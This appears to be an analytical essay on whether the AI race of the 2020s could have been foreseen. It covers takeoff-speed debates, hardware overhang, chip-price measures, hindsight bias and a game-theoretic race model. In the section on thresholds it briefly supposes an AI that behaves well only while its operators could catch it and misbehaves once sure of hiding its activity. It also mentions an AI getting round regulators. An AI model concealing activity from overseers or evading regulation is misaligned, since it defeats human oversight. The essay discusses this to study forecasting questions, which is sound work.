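# Could the AI race have been foreseen? Gradual progress, hardware prices and why takeoff can seem sudden

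## The claim and how it can be tested

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Researchers have long disagreed about how sudden it will be. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay, contrasts two early views. The economist Robin Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, which changed everything over decades without a single moment when it "happened". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected AI to leap to superhuman levels soon after researchers began to build human-like systems.

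In a later argument, as in Hanson's, progress is gradual, but most people still experience the change as abrupt. Weaker systems would earn money first, developers would compete for chips, and chip prices would rise, all of it publicly visible. If this is right, an attentive observer could have foreseen the AI race of the 2020s.

In an invented example, a firm builds a program that answers letters for insurance companies. The program makes mistakes, but it is cheap enough that a few insurers buy it. The firm uses the income to rent more chips and train a better version, which wins more customers. Two rivals see the sales figures and start renting chips from the same data centres. Chip factories need years to expand, so the data-centre owners raise their rates, and all three firms pay because each fears falling a version behind. Each version is slightly better than the last. A law firm tries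 the program once a year, and for three years the partners find that checking its drafts takes longer than writing the letters. In the fourth year checking is quicker. Within a month everyone at the law firm uses the program, and the partners tell their friends that AI appeared suddenly.

Nothing jumped in that story except the law firm's use of the program. The level of reliability or skill at which a system becomes worth using for a given task is its usefulness threshold, and the program crossed the lawyers' threshold with an ordinary small step. The story runs together four statements, each of which could turn out false:

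- Gradual progress: the capabilities of AI systems rise by degrees, with a somewhat weaker system before each strong one.
- Early competition: rivalry between developers shows in money and behaviour well before AI transforms the world.
- Dearer hardware: developers' demand for computing power pushes hardware prices up.
- Felt suddenness: most observers experience a sudden change all the same.

### Takeoff, races and compute

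Writers define the start and end of takeoff differently. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures it from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects about a year and a half between the two at full speed, and Gan (2026) builds an economic model of that period in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The claim about the race requires a broader definition of takeoff, because much of what it describes (early products, profits and bidding for chips) would happen before an AI could automate software engineering.

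In a gradual takeoff, AI reaches each level of capability and impact only after reaching a somewhat lower one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the idea a numerical form in 2018 by tying it to the growth of world output. Many people call it "slow takeoff", an unfortunate name because speed isn't part of the definition. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time, because AI helps to build better AI throughout and not just near the end. Astral Codex Ten compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly above or below its neighbours but nobody would want to ski down. The comparison appears in an essay on a forecast by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs,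 by economic value, to all of them in only about three years. A takeoff that fast could still be gradual, but not if it included a discontinuity, which is a single jump that puts a measure many years ahead of its earlier trend.

A race dynamic occurs when each developer moves faster, or takes less care, because it expects its rivals to do so. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) attributes this to how the gains and risks of speed are shared. A laboratory that arrives earlier improves its own odds of winning the market, but it bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, because a catastrophe would hit everyone. In Gan's model, if one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals only partly match it, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a related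 model by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In their model, firms may keep racing towards artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) even when they expect the result to do more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies in such a race can all end up spending less on safety than they would like without any of them gaining an advantage.

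Some people reject the word "race" altogether. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out that competition in AI has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so fast that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. This is a good objection to the belief that the United States or China could win permanently, but a weaker one to the definition above, which concerns how developers behave. Firms can still push one another to hurry when there is no finish line, and Arbel and Tokson themselves worry that talk of a race may make developers hurry.

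Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, which in practice means chips and the data centres and electricity they need. In both papers, Gan distinguishes three uses: serving customers (inference), research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. All three draw on the same chips, so a popular product leaves fewer for research, and its developer has reason to seek more chips for both customers and research. Progress also comes from better methods, which can yield the same capability from less compute (algorithmic progress). Forecasters such as Davidson combine compute and algorithmic progress into a single quantity, "effective compute".

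### Four meanings of "hardware prices"

When somebody remarks that AI hardware has become expensive, the remark may concern any of four quantities, and they need not move together.

The purchase price is what a buyer pays for a chip. It excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes about its own figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, notes that most of these chips have no list price, so it uses reported deals, order values and executives' remarks to estimate what buyers paid.

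The rental price is what it costs to hire one AI chip for one hour, so it normally has to cover the running costs as well. It varies with the terms. A customer may hire by the hour at the current (or "spot") rate or sign a one-year contract, and the contract price reflects both sides' guesses about the months ahead. The research firm SemiAnalysis combines the two kinds of price into one index, using surveys and data collected online (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*).

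The price per computation is the cost of a fixed amount of calculation. It can fall even as chips get more expensive, because newer chips do more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but does roughly 200 times the work. Total spending is what all buyers spend on chips, and it can rise sharply even if prices stay the same, because buyers can buy more chips.

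This example uses invented numbers to show the difference. Chip A is sold in both years, and chip B goes on sale in the second. A "job" is a standard calculation.

| Chip and year | Purchase price | Rent per hour | Jobs per hour | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A, year one | $20,000 | $2.00 | 100 | 2.0 cents |
| Chip A, year two | $18,000 | $2.40 | 100 | 2.4 cents |
| Chip B, year two | $50,000 | $6.00 | 400 | 1.5 cents |

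Suppose a developer hires chip A for 1,000 hours in year one and chip B for 1,000 hours in year two. Its bill rises from $2,000 to $6,000, so each hour costs three times as much. But it gets 400,000 jobs done instead of 100,000, so each job costs 25 percent less. A newspaper could accurately report either that chip rents had tripled or that computing had become 25 percent cheaper. A smaller firm that cannot get chip B, because larger customers have reserved the whole supply, pays 20 percent more than last year for the same work.

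The small firm's chip is the better gauge of scarcity. Chip A does the same work per hour in both years, so a change in its rent cannot come from better technology. The rent of an ageing chip would normally fall as newer ones undercut it, so even a flat rent suggests a shortage. In the table, chip A's purchase price drops while its rent rises. This can happen because a buyer pays for years of future use and may expect the shortage to pass.

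*The Price of Progress* (2025) studies the price of what AI produces, meaning the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance. This cost is separate from the other four quantities, and better algorithms can lower it even while every chip gets more expensive.

### What would count as a prediction

People are bad at remembering how uncertain they used to be. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias as the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. In its example, a voter gives Barack Obama a 60 percent chance of winning in August 2008 and concludes after the election that the chance had been at least 80 percent. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, found that people who were told how an episode ended rated that ending as more likely, whether or not it was true. In a newer experiment, reported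 in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 61 percent when told to judge in hindsight and about 50 percent when told to judge in foresight.

Two of the conditions that Roese and Vohs list are a problem for anyone who thinks the AI race was predictable. Hindsight bias is stronger when the story is better, and surprise can strengthen it once people find a way to explain the surprise. The story of the insurers and the lawyers is tidy, and it includes an explanation of why everybody was surprised.

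A memory of having seen it coming is very weak evidence of foresight. A prediction has to be a dated statement, specific enough to fail, with a stated or implied probability. If somebody wrote in 2012 that "AI will become important and companies will compete over it", the statement has a date, but it could hardly have turned out wrong. "By the end of 2020, at least three companies will each spend a billion dollars a year on chips for AI; 60 percent" is specific enough to fail and gives a probability. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay about developments its author had missed, similarly requires a description detailed enough to single out the scenario and a probability that is more than trivial. The essay also concedes that its author's sense of having been able to do better may be hindsight bias.

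People can express a probability through a bet as well as a number. Someone who pays $20 for a contract that returns $100 if chip rents double, and nothing otherwise, is acting as if the chance were at least one in five, unless they are insuring against some other loss. Even with a stated probability, one forecast is weak evidence of foresight, because events with a 60 percent chance fail to happen four times in ten. Thousands of people write about the future of AI, so some will be right by luck, and it helps to know what else the same person predicted.

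Asking whether the AI race could have been foreseen can mean asking whether anyone predicted it, whether well-informed people generally expected it, or whether the evidence at the time justified expecting it. A single correct forecast answers only the first question. The answer to the third depends on the date, because a development that could not reasonably have been foreseen in 2010 may be fairly likely on the evidence of 2020.

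### What would count against each statement

A large enough jump in what AI systems can do would count against gradual progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of past technologies, measures a jump by how many years of progress it represents at the earlier rate. A jump of 10 to 100 years is a moderate discontinuity, and one of 100 or more is large. The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend used for comparison. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend, but 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that naval ships seem to have followed. Choosing a trend is even harder for AI, since many of its measures are only a few years old.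 A ten-year threshold is also high for such a young field. If a system arrived four years ahead of trend across a wide range of tasks, with no weaker version in use before it, that should be some evidence against gradual progress, even though the jump would fall below the threshold.

The claim that competition would begin early would be false if the strongest systems came from a project with little income and no serious rivals, or if the money arrived only after AI had already transformed the economy. Heavy spending alone does not prove there is a race, because five firms may each spend billions in the expectation of customers, and each might have spent as much without rivals. Evidence of a race would be developers reacting to rivals, for example by bringing a release forward, cutting a safety test short, or raising a budget in the weeks after a competitor's announcement. If developers kept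 to the same timetables and precautions whatever their rivals did, the spending would be an investment boom without a race.

The claim that hardware becomes more expensive would be weakened if the rental price of the same chip stayed flat or fell while the use of AI grew strongly, after allowing for the normal decline in price as a chip ages. This could happen if manufacturers expanded as fast as demand did. A price rise wouldn't be enough to prove the claim, because an export ban or a factory fire also raises prices. Sales figures help to distinguish these causes, since sales tend to rise along with prices when demand grows but fall when supply shrinks. To serve as a warning, the price rise must also come before everyone has noticed the race.

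Felt suddenness is the hardest of the four to test. Dated surveys and forecasts would count against it if they showed that ordinary observers expected roughly what came, or that their sense of change grew in step with the systems' progress. But real jumps also surprise people, so surprise fits the claim only where separate measurements show steady progress. Without that condition, the claim would be almost impossible to refute, because its defenders could cite any smooth curve as proof of gradual progress and any surprise as proof of felt suddenness.

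A race that built up in plain sight could still surprise lawyers and teachers, but it is less likely to have surprised the people who finance developers and buy chips, because they were watching. Davidson's model, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, includes a "wakeup time", a single date after which everyone realises that AI is a big deal and spending on training jumps. Astral Codex Ten regards the single date as a modelling convenience and expects the real awakening to be gradual. If investors did wake up all at once, the markets that were supposed to provide early warning would also have changed suddenly.

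## What was expected of races and hardware before 2018

Hanson and Yudkowsky set out their expectations in late 2008, in a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to the reader's guide *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" means a very fast takeoff). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky is a researcher, published the blog posts as a book in 2013.

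Hanson reasoned from the way inventions build on one another. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. He thought gradual change could still be fast. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the early literature, reports his suggestion that AI might make the economy double in months instead of years. People could check that number only once the transition had begun, so it was no use as a warning.

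Yudkowsky reasoned from what a mind could do if it could edit itself. Evolution made humans cleverer without changing how evolution works, and humans cannot rewrite their own brains, but an AI might improve the process that was improving it. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that this requires there to be large improvements of that kind to find. Yudkowsky has since conceded that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, generalised much earlier and faster in the 2010s than in the picture he had argued for.

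### The hardware overhang

Another early argument was that the suddenness of takeoff would depend on how many chips already existed. A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computing power that a new AI method could use at once. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, described the core of the idea in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he expected the software for a thinking machine to arrive some time after the hardware was good enough, because developing it would take many false starts. He thought sceptics would get good press until the software arrived.

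Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, two researchers on the future of AI, wrote *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) for a conference in Munich that October. The paper starts from a forecast by Vinge and others that computing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, that the software would follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. The forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong, but not before 2060.

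The second step is the weak one. Sandberg's account of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress depended on rare insights that had to come one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

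The speed of the change then depends on whether hardware or software comes last. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need roughly the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving no hardware for more copies. Growth from there is limited by the supply of hardware. If software is the limit, hardware will have kept improving for years after it was good enough, so once the software works, its makers can run a great many copies or one very fast one.

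Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Suppose a machine that can run one human-level AI costs $100 million today, and its price halves every two years. If the software is ready now, a laboratory with $100 million can run one copy, and two years later the same budget could run two. If the software takes twenty years, the price will have halved ten times, to just under $100,000, and $100 million will buy enough hardware to run about 1,000 copies on the first day.

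Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the arrival of AI would be fairly smooth and predictable if it came early, and very sharp if it came late. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently argue that it would be both late and smooth. The two gave no dates for "early" and "late", so their conclusion is hard to refute as stated.

This argument counts against a forecast of rising hardware prices. In the sharp version, chips are cheap and plentiful until the breakthrough, and buyers bid up prices only afterwards, when everybody wants to run the new software. Somebody watching chip prices would see no warning until it was too late. In the other version, hardware is the limit and developers already want more than they can get, so prices rise for a long time before the breakthrough. Sandberg described that version, but he wrote about the growth of hardware and did not forecast its price.

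*Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a more specific prediction from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who expected the first AI to run on a computer "several orders of magnitude faster than needed" for human-level intelligence. That means at least a hundred times faster, so the prediction would be wrong if the first such system needed most of the computing power its makers could get.

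Sandberg's account leaves out training. Modern AI systems have to learn before they can work, which usually takes far more computing power than running a single copy. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 chips for three months to train a system, and a finished copy runs on ten. When training ends, the same chips can run 1,000 copies. The developer ends up with a small overhang of its own, even though hardware was scarce until then. Tallinn could therefore turn out to be right about running AI systems even if he is wrong about training them.

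It was also hard to tell whether an overhang already existed. Sotala and Yampolskiy collect estimates of the brain's computing capacity that range from 10^14 operations per second (the roboticist Hans Moravec) to 10^17 (the philosopher Nick Bostrom). The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 managed about 10^16, enough to run about a hundred brains by Moravec's estimate or a tenth of one by Bostrom's. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the units for brains and computers don't convert reliably, so the comparison is rough.

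### Would using the chips early help?

If unused hardware makes the change sudden, it may seem safer to build AI early, while chips are still weak and expensive. Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute a version of this argument to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author J. Pitt, who thought that work on primitive hardware would progress gradually. Sandberg considered a similar idea, removing the software limits right away, but presumed that this would be very hard.

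The problem with the proposal is that an overhang can come back. The causes of a sudden jump that Sotala and Yampolskiy list include a conceptual breakthrough that lets AI run on far less hardware. If every chip in the world were busy running a total of 10,000 copies of some system, a new method that needed a hundredth of the computing power would let the same chips run a million copies. Early success also brings in money for more chip factories, so more chips are available when a later breakthrough comes.

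Sotala and Yampolskiy make the related point that a takeoff can be soft for a while and then turn hard. They imagine ten calm years that give people a false sense of security until a breakthrough in hardware ends them. The same thing could happen without new hardware, as AI takes over the work of AI research. Suppose the machines' share of that work takes almost no time, so that the human share sets the pace. Cutting the human share from all of the work to half of it doubles the speed, which may not worry anybody. Cutting it from half to one percent makes research fifty times faster again. (Sotala and Yampolskiy write "ninety-nine times", but Amdahl's law, the rule they compare this to, gives fifty.)

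Rising chip prices would be decent evidence that hardware is scarce for the methods in use at the time, but much weaker evidence about whether a better method is about to make it plentiful.

### The race model of 2013

Sandberg expected that a sharp breakthrough would give the first developer a strong advantage and tempt everyone to compromise on safety. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) discussed such arms races, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled one mathematically.

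In their model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI, so the model assumes that precautions slow a team down. The AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

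A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/n. A team no longer benefits from cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). With two teams,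 full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

Now suppose the same two teams can see each other's capabilities, which are 0.7 and 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.2, its score is 0.5, and the weaker team can match that only by dropping all precautions and making disaster certain. If the stronger team chose 0.3 instead, its score would fall to 0.4, and the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.1. At full enmity the weaker team would do this, because it prefers a one-in-ten chance of its own success to letting its rival succeed. The stronger team therefore stays at 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. In general, at full enmity, the stronger team's safety level can be no greater than its lead. The average lead between two random teams is one third, so the overall chance of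 disaster is 67 percent.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster, with µ = 1 except in the last row:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, full enmity, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

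Less enmity always lowers the risk. So does a higher µ, because a team gains less by skimping on safety when skill counts for more. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

The model's least intuitive result is that ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, and is usually safer. This result matters most for a race that builds up in public. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, since people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. As products, sales and test results appear, developers learn where they stand, which moves the situation towards the right of the table. Outsiders could use the same figures as a warning, but rivals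 could read them too.

The model is not a forecast. It assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that only one team matters afterwards, that faster development is less safe, and that all the teams dislike one another equally. It includes no dates, money or chips. Teams get their capability by chance, whereas a real developer can buy some of it, and no team earns anything before the race ends. The model therefore couldn't have predicted a bidding war for hardware. But its claim that developers take less care when a close rival appears can be tested against how firms behaved in the 2020s.

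### Money and release

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how money might drive the AI race long before it ends. Employers automate a task when a machine can do it almost as well as a person for less money. Early AI systems needed heavy modification for each new task, so the tasks left over would be those that require flexibility. These tasks would make up a growing share of the economy, which would increase the reward for building a more general system. Each round of automation would therefore make the next more valuable, which is close to the account in which weaker systems earn money first. They gave no sums or dates, though, and "possibly within the next several decades" covers a wide range of dates.

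Sotala and Yampolskiy were more definite about what owners would do with capable systems. They expected owners to release them and let them act, because a system that acts is more useful, although many people hoped to keep advanced AI safe by letting it only answer questions. Their main example was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and a firm that had a person check each trade would lose its advantage. They expected the financial markets to adopt most advances towards general AI quickly. Their other example was the United States armed forces, which were moving from weapons that needed a human order to fire towards weapons that a human only supervised. They wrote that an arms race might leave people little choice but to give AI systems more control wherever the stakes are high, opponents are active and speed matters.

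This prediction would have been wrong if developers had kept their best systems as question-answerers, with a person approving every action, while customers were asking for more. Sotala and Yampolskiy also report a prediction by the economist James Miller that more developers would mean more risk-taking, because each would reason that if it held back, another would take the risk first. Miller applied this to companies as well as countries.

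The survey contains two statements that suggest different answers to whether outsiders would see a race coming. The first, taken from Miller and another author, is that a country could develop AI with much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons need, so a project would be hard to detect. The second is Sotala and Yampolskiy's own remark that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. Either statement could turn out to be wrong. If the leading systems needed enormous data centres, the first would be wrong and the second right. The survey also cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that governments could easily regulate chip progress because it depended on a few expensive factories. That dependence also implies that supply would be slow to follow a surge in demand, though this was not his point.

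By September 2017, at least one company thought an AI race was already visible. GoodAI's *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017) described investment in AI companies as reaching "astronomical amounts" and said that "the extreme competition is real" and was affecting where researchers chose to work. GoodAI develops AI and was promoting its own work on avoiding races, so it had some reason to stress the danger, but its statement is still some evidence that competition was visible before 2018.

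### No shared alarm

People can see signs of a race without agreeing on what they mean. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Goertzel and Pitt's suggestion that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made artificial general intelligence (AGI) seem possible to everyone, as the Soviet satellite did for space flight. Yudkowsky thought that no such moment would come. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced, begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room, and five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when with two actors who pretended not to care.

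Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone acts calm and is reassured by the calm of the others. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving acceptable because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected plenty of evidence that AGI was coming, but no sign ten, five or two years ahead that everybody would recognise and agree on.

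He supported this with cases in which the people closest to an invention misjudged it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but helped build the first aeroplane two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because they are striking, so they don't show how often experts get the timing roughly right.

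Yudkowsky's survey evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers who were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of this within 44 years. Others, asked when machines could take over every occupation, gave even odds within 121 years. Yudkowsky concluded that they had no real estimate. In the comments on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, readers pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, including one they expected to be automated especially late. Their date for all occupations had to be at least as late, which explains at least part of the gap.

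Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no program would reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. The best recent result was between 50 and 60 percent, and a few months later a program reached about 70. This prediction was a better test than "decades away" because it gave a date and a number that could be checked.

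Yudkowsky's central claim is hard to refute, because an alarm in his sense requires almost universal agreement, which is rare. Some of his side remarks were easier to refute. For example, he gave a significant probability to a scenario in which a secret project develops AGI and people outside it see little sign of AGI until the equivalent of Hiroshima. A large public industry selling ever better AI would count against that scenario, but not against his central claim, because people can watch an industry grow and still disagree about where it is heading.

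Grace (2021) argues that people can respond to a danger without a clear alarm. People often ignore real fire alarms, as she shows with videos and a collection of tweets from airports, hospitals and subway stations. They still escape most dangers, because evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. She argues that the fear of looking foolish slows the response to AI but doesn't stop it. This account fits better with a race whose signs build up over years. An investor who buys chips because sales are rising doesn't need anyone else to agree that AGI is near, and others can then infer some of that investor's opinion from the higher chip price.

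In his essay, Yudkowsky listed the conditions under which leading researchers said they would believe that AGI was close. One was an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", which he equated with AGI having already arrived. The release of ChatGPT later provided a rough test of that remark. A reader of the essay wrote that ChatGPT did seem pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether that made it an AGI or whether the impression was wrong.

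## The argument over gradual takeoff, 2018 to 2021

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay posted on his blog on 24 February 2018. Yudkowsky replied to it passage by passage in an online chat on 14 September 2021, and the two then argued until after midnight. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), quotes much of the essay and includes predictions from both.

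### Christiano's argument

Christiano inferred that somebody will have a slightly less intelligent AI before anybody has an extremely intelligent one, because a bad version of something is easier to build than a good one. He argued that the lesser system would change the world almost as much, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If that holds at every level of intelligence, each very large effect follows a somewhat smaller one. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had transformed, and where most people were probably already alarmed.

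The step about effects needs more support than the step about building, because something almost complete can still be useless, like a bridge that reaches 95 percent of the way across a river. Christiano supported it mainly by arguing that developers will be trying to make AI useful. He developed this point in answer to what he considered the best argument against him, the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, yet only humans build power stations. If AI developed the same way, the last system before human level would be nearly worthless. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to do science or run an economy, and that a quality nobody is trying to improve can change very suddenly. AI developers, he argued, will aim at usefulness from the start. If a general ability to learn is valuable, they will accept a slow and expensive system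 to have it early, so the ability will first appear in a weak form.

He also made an economic argument. If a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could probably have raised $5 billion to train one that would only transform it, and collected six months of enormous profits. An investor who noticed this would not have waited for the better system. The same reasoning applies to the $5 billion project, and so on down to products that earn very little. This changes the claim from one about technology to one about competition, because it requires many investors to be watching the same opportunities.

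Christiano answered several other objections in the same way. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it. Today's AI takes years to deploy, and he expected systems with intermediate deployment times to come before a powerful AI that takes very little time. He accepted that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to the pattern, but he had seen no argument for a jump in AI as good as the arguments for a jump in explosives. He still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to Astral Codex Ten.

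### The four-year test

Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year. In a gradual takeoff, output doubles over a four-year period (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it first doubles within a single year (100 percent). He expected the same pattern at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling (about 9 percent a year) before a two-year doubling (about 41 percent). World output has been growing 3 or 4 percent a year, which doubles it roughly every twenty years.

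These three invented paths show how the test works. In each of them, output doubles in year five.

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total growth, years 1 to 4 | Gradual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 18% | 25% | 40% | 100% | 131% | Yes |
| B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 40% | 100% | 63% | No |
| C | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 100% | 13% | No |

Path B fails the test, although growth of 10 percent and then 40 percent would be front-page news for two years beforehand. A takeoff can therefore count as fast by this definition and still give clear warning. The test also can't confirm a gradual takeoff until output has already doubled at an extraordinary rate.

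AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same rule to estimates of past output and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. These early figures depend heavily on guesses about population. Christiano had meant to choose a threshold faster than any precedent. He accepted that he had got this wrong, but suspected that better data would make the exceptions less pronounced. No exception has occurred since 3000 BC, even during the Industrial Revolution. An AI takeoff that failed the test would be more abrupt, relative to earlier growth, than industrialisation was.

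Yudkowsky readily predicted that it would fail. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone, with no period of 30 or 300 percent growth in between.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful system would have precursors. But he thought this was true of almost any invention, and that one could infer almost nothing from it about what the precursors could do. The first working nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago, had a precursor an hour earlier that almost worked. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none flew at a fifth of its speed.

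The reactor is Yudkowsky's best example because such a small difference has such a large effect. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the reaction dies out, and if they produce 1,001, it grows. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 generations the first reaction has less than one neutron left and the second has about 22 million. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI might cross a similar threshold, with a tiny change in design separating a system that soon runs out of improvements from one that keeps finding more.

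Crossing the threshold leads to a very different outcome, but a reaction grows quickly because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 1,001 in the next generation, doubling takes 693 generations. If each generation of AI took a week to build the next and growth per generation were the same, one doubling would take thirteen years. We therefore can't infer from the comparison that takeoff will be sudden without estimating how long each round of improvement takes and how much it gains.

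Christiano made a similar objection in the chat. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was improving about as fast as they were, with a doubling time of around a year, and saw no reason this would happen only once AI could double in ten seconds. He imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling the speed again in six months, then in three. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to no more than a year, however many doublings there are. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this kind of progress "continuous, but fast".

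This is a problem for his test, because a four-year doubling of output can't fit into one year. AI would have to raise output a great deal before it doubled the speed of research. Otherwise his view could pass the test only if the economy adopted powerful AI slowly once it existed, which isn't the orderly build-up he described.

Yudkowsky had several other reasons to doubt that a system with 95 percent of the technology would have even a tenth of the impact. One was that ability might not rise in proportion to the number of ideas in a design. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, contained little that was new, but in his view it broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano, who admitted that he did not know the details, estimated the jump at a few years of progress. He attributed it to investment, since individual programmers had set the earlier records and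 a large laboratory set the new one.

An AI's surroundings can also create a threshold. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its activity would behave well because its operators would otherwise catch it, while an AI sure of hiding everything would misbehave. Yudkowsky thought regulation worked in a similar way. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing to economic output. Only an AI powerful enough to get round the regulators would noticeably raise output.

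Yudkowsky looked for earlier companies with 95 percent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, or a forerunner of Bitcoin with a tenth of its transactions, and could think of none. These cases are less persuasive, because the winner in such markets tends to take nearly everything, and a near-copy can fail for that reason alone. He conceded that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their most important product, and Christiano's argument requires this only of the AI industry as a whole.

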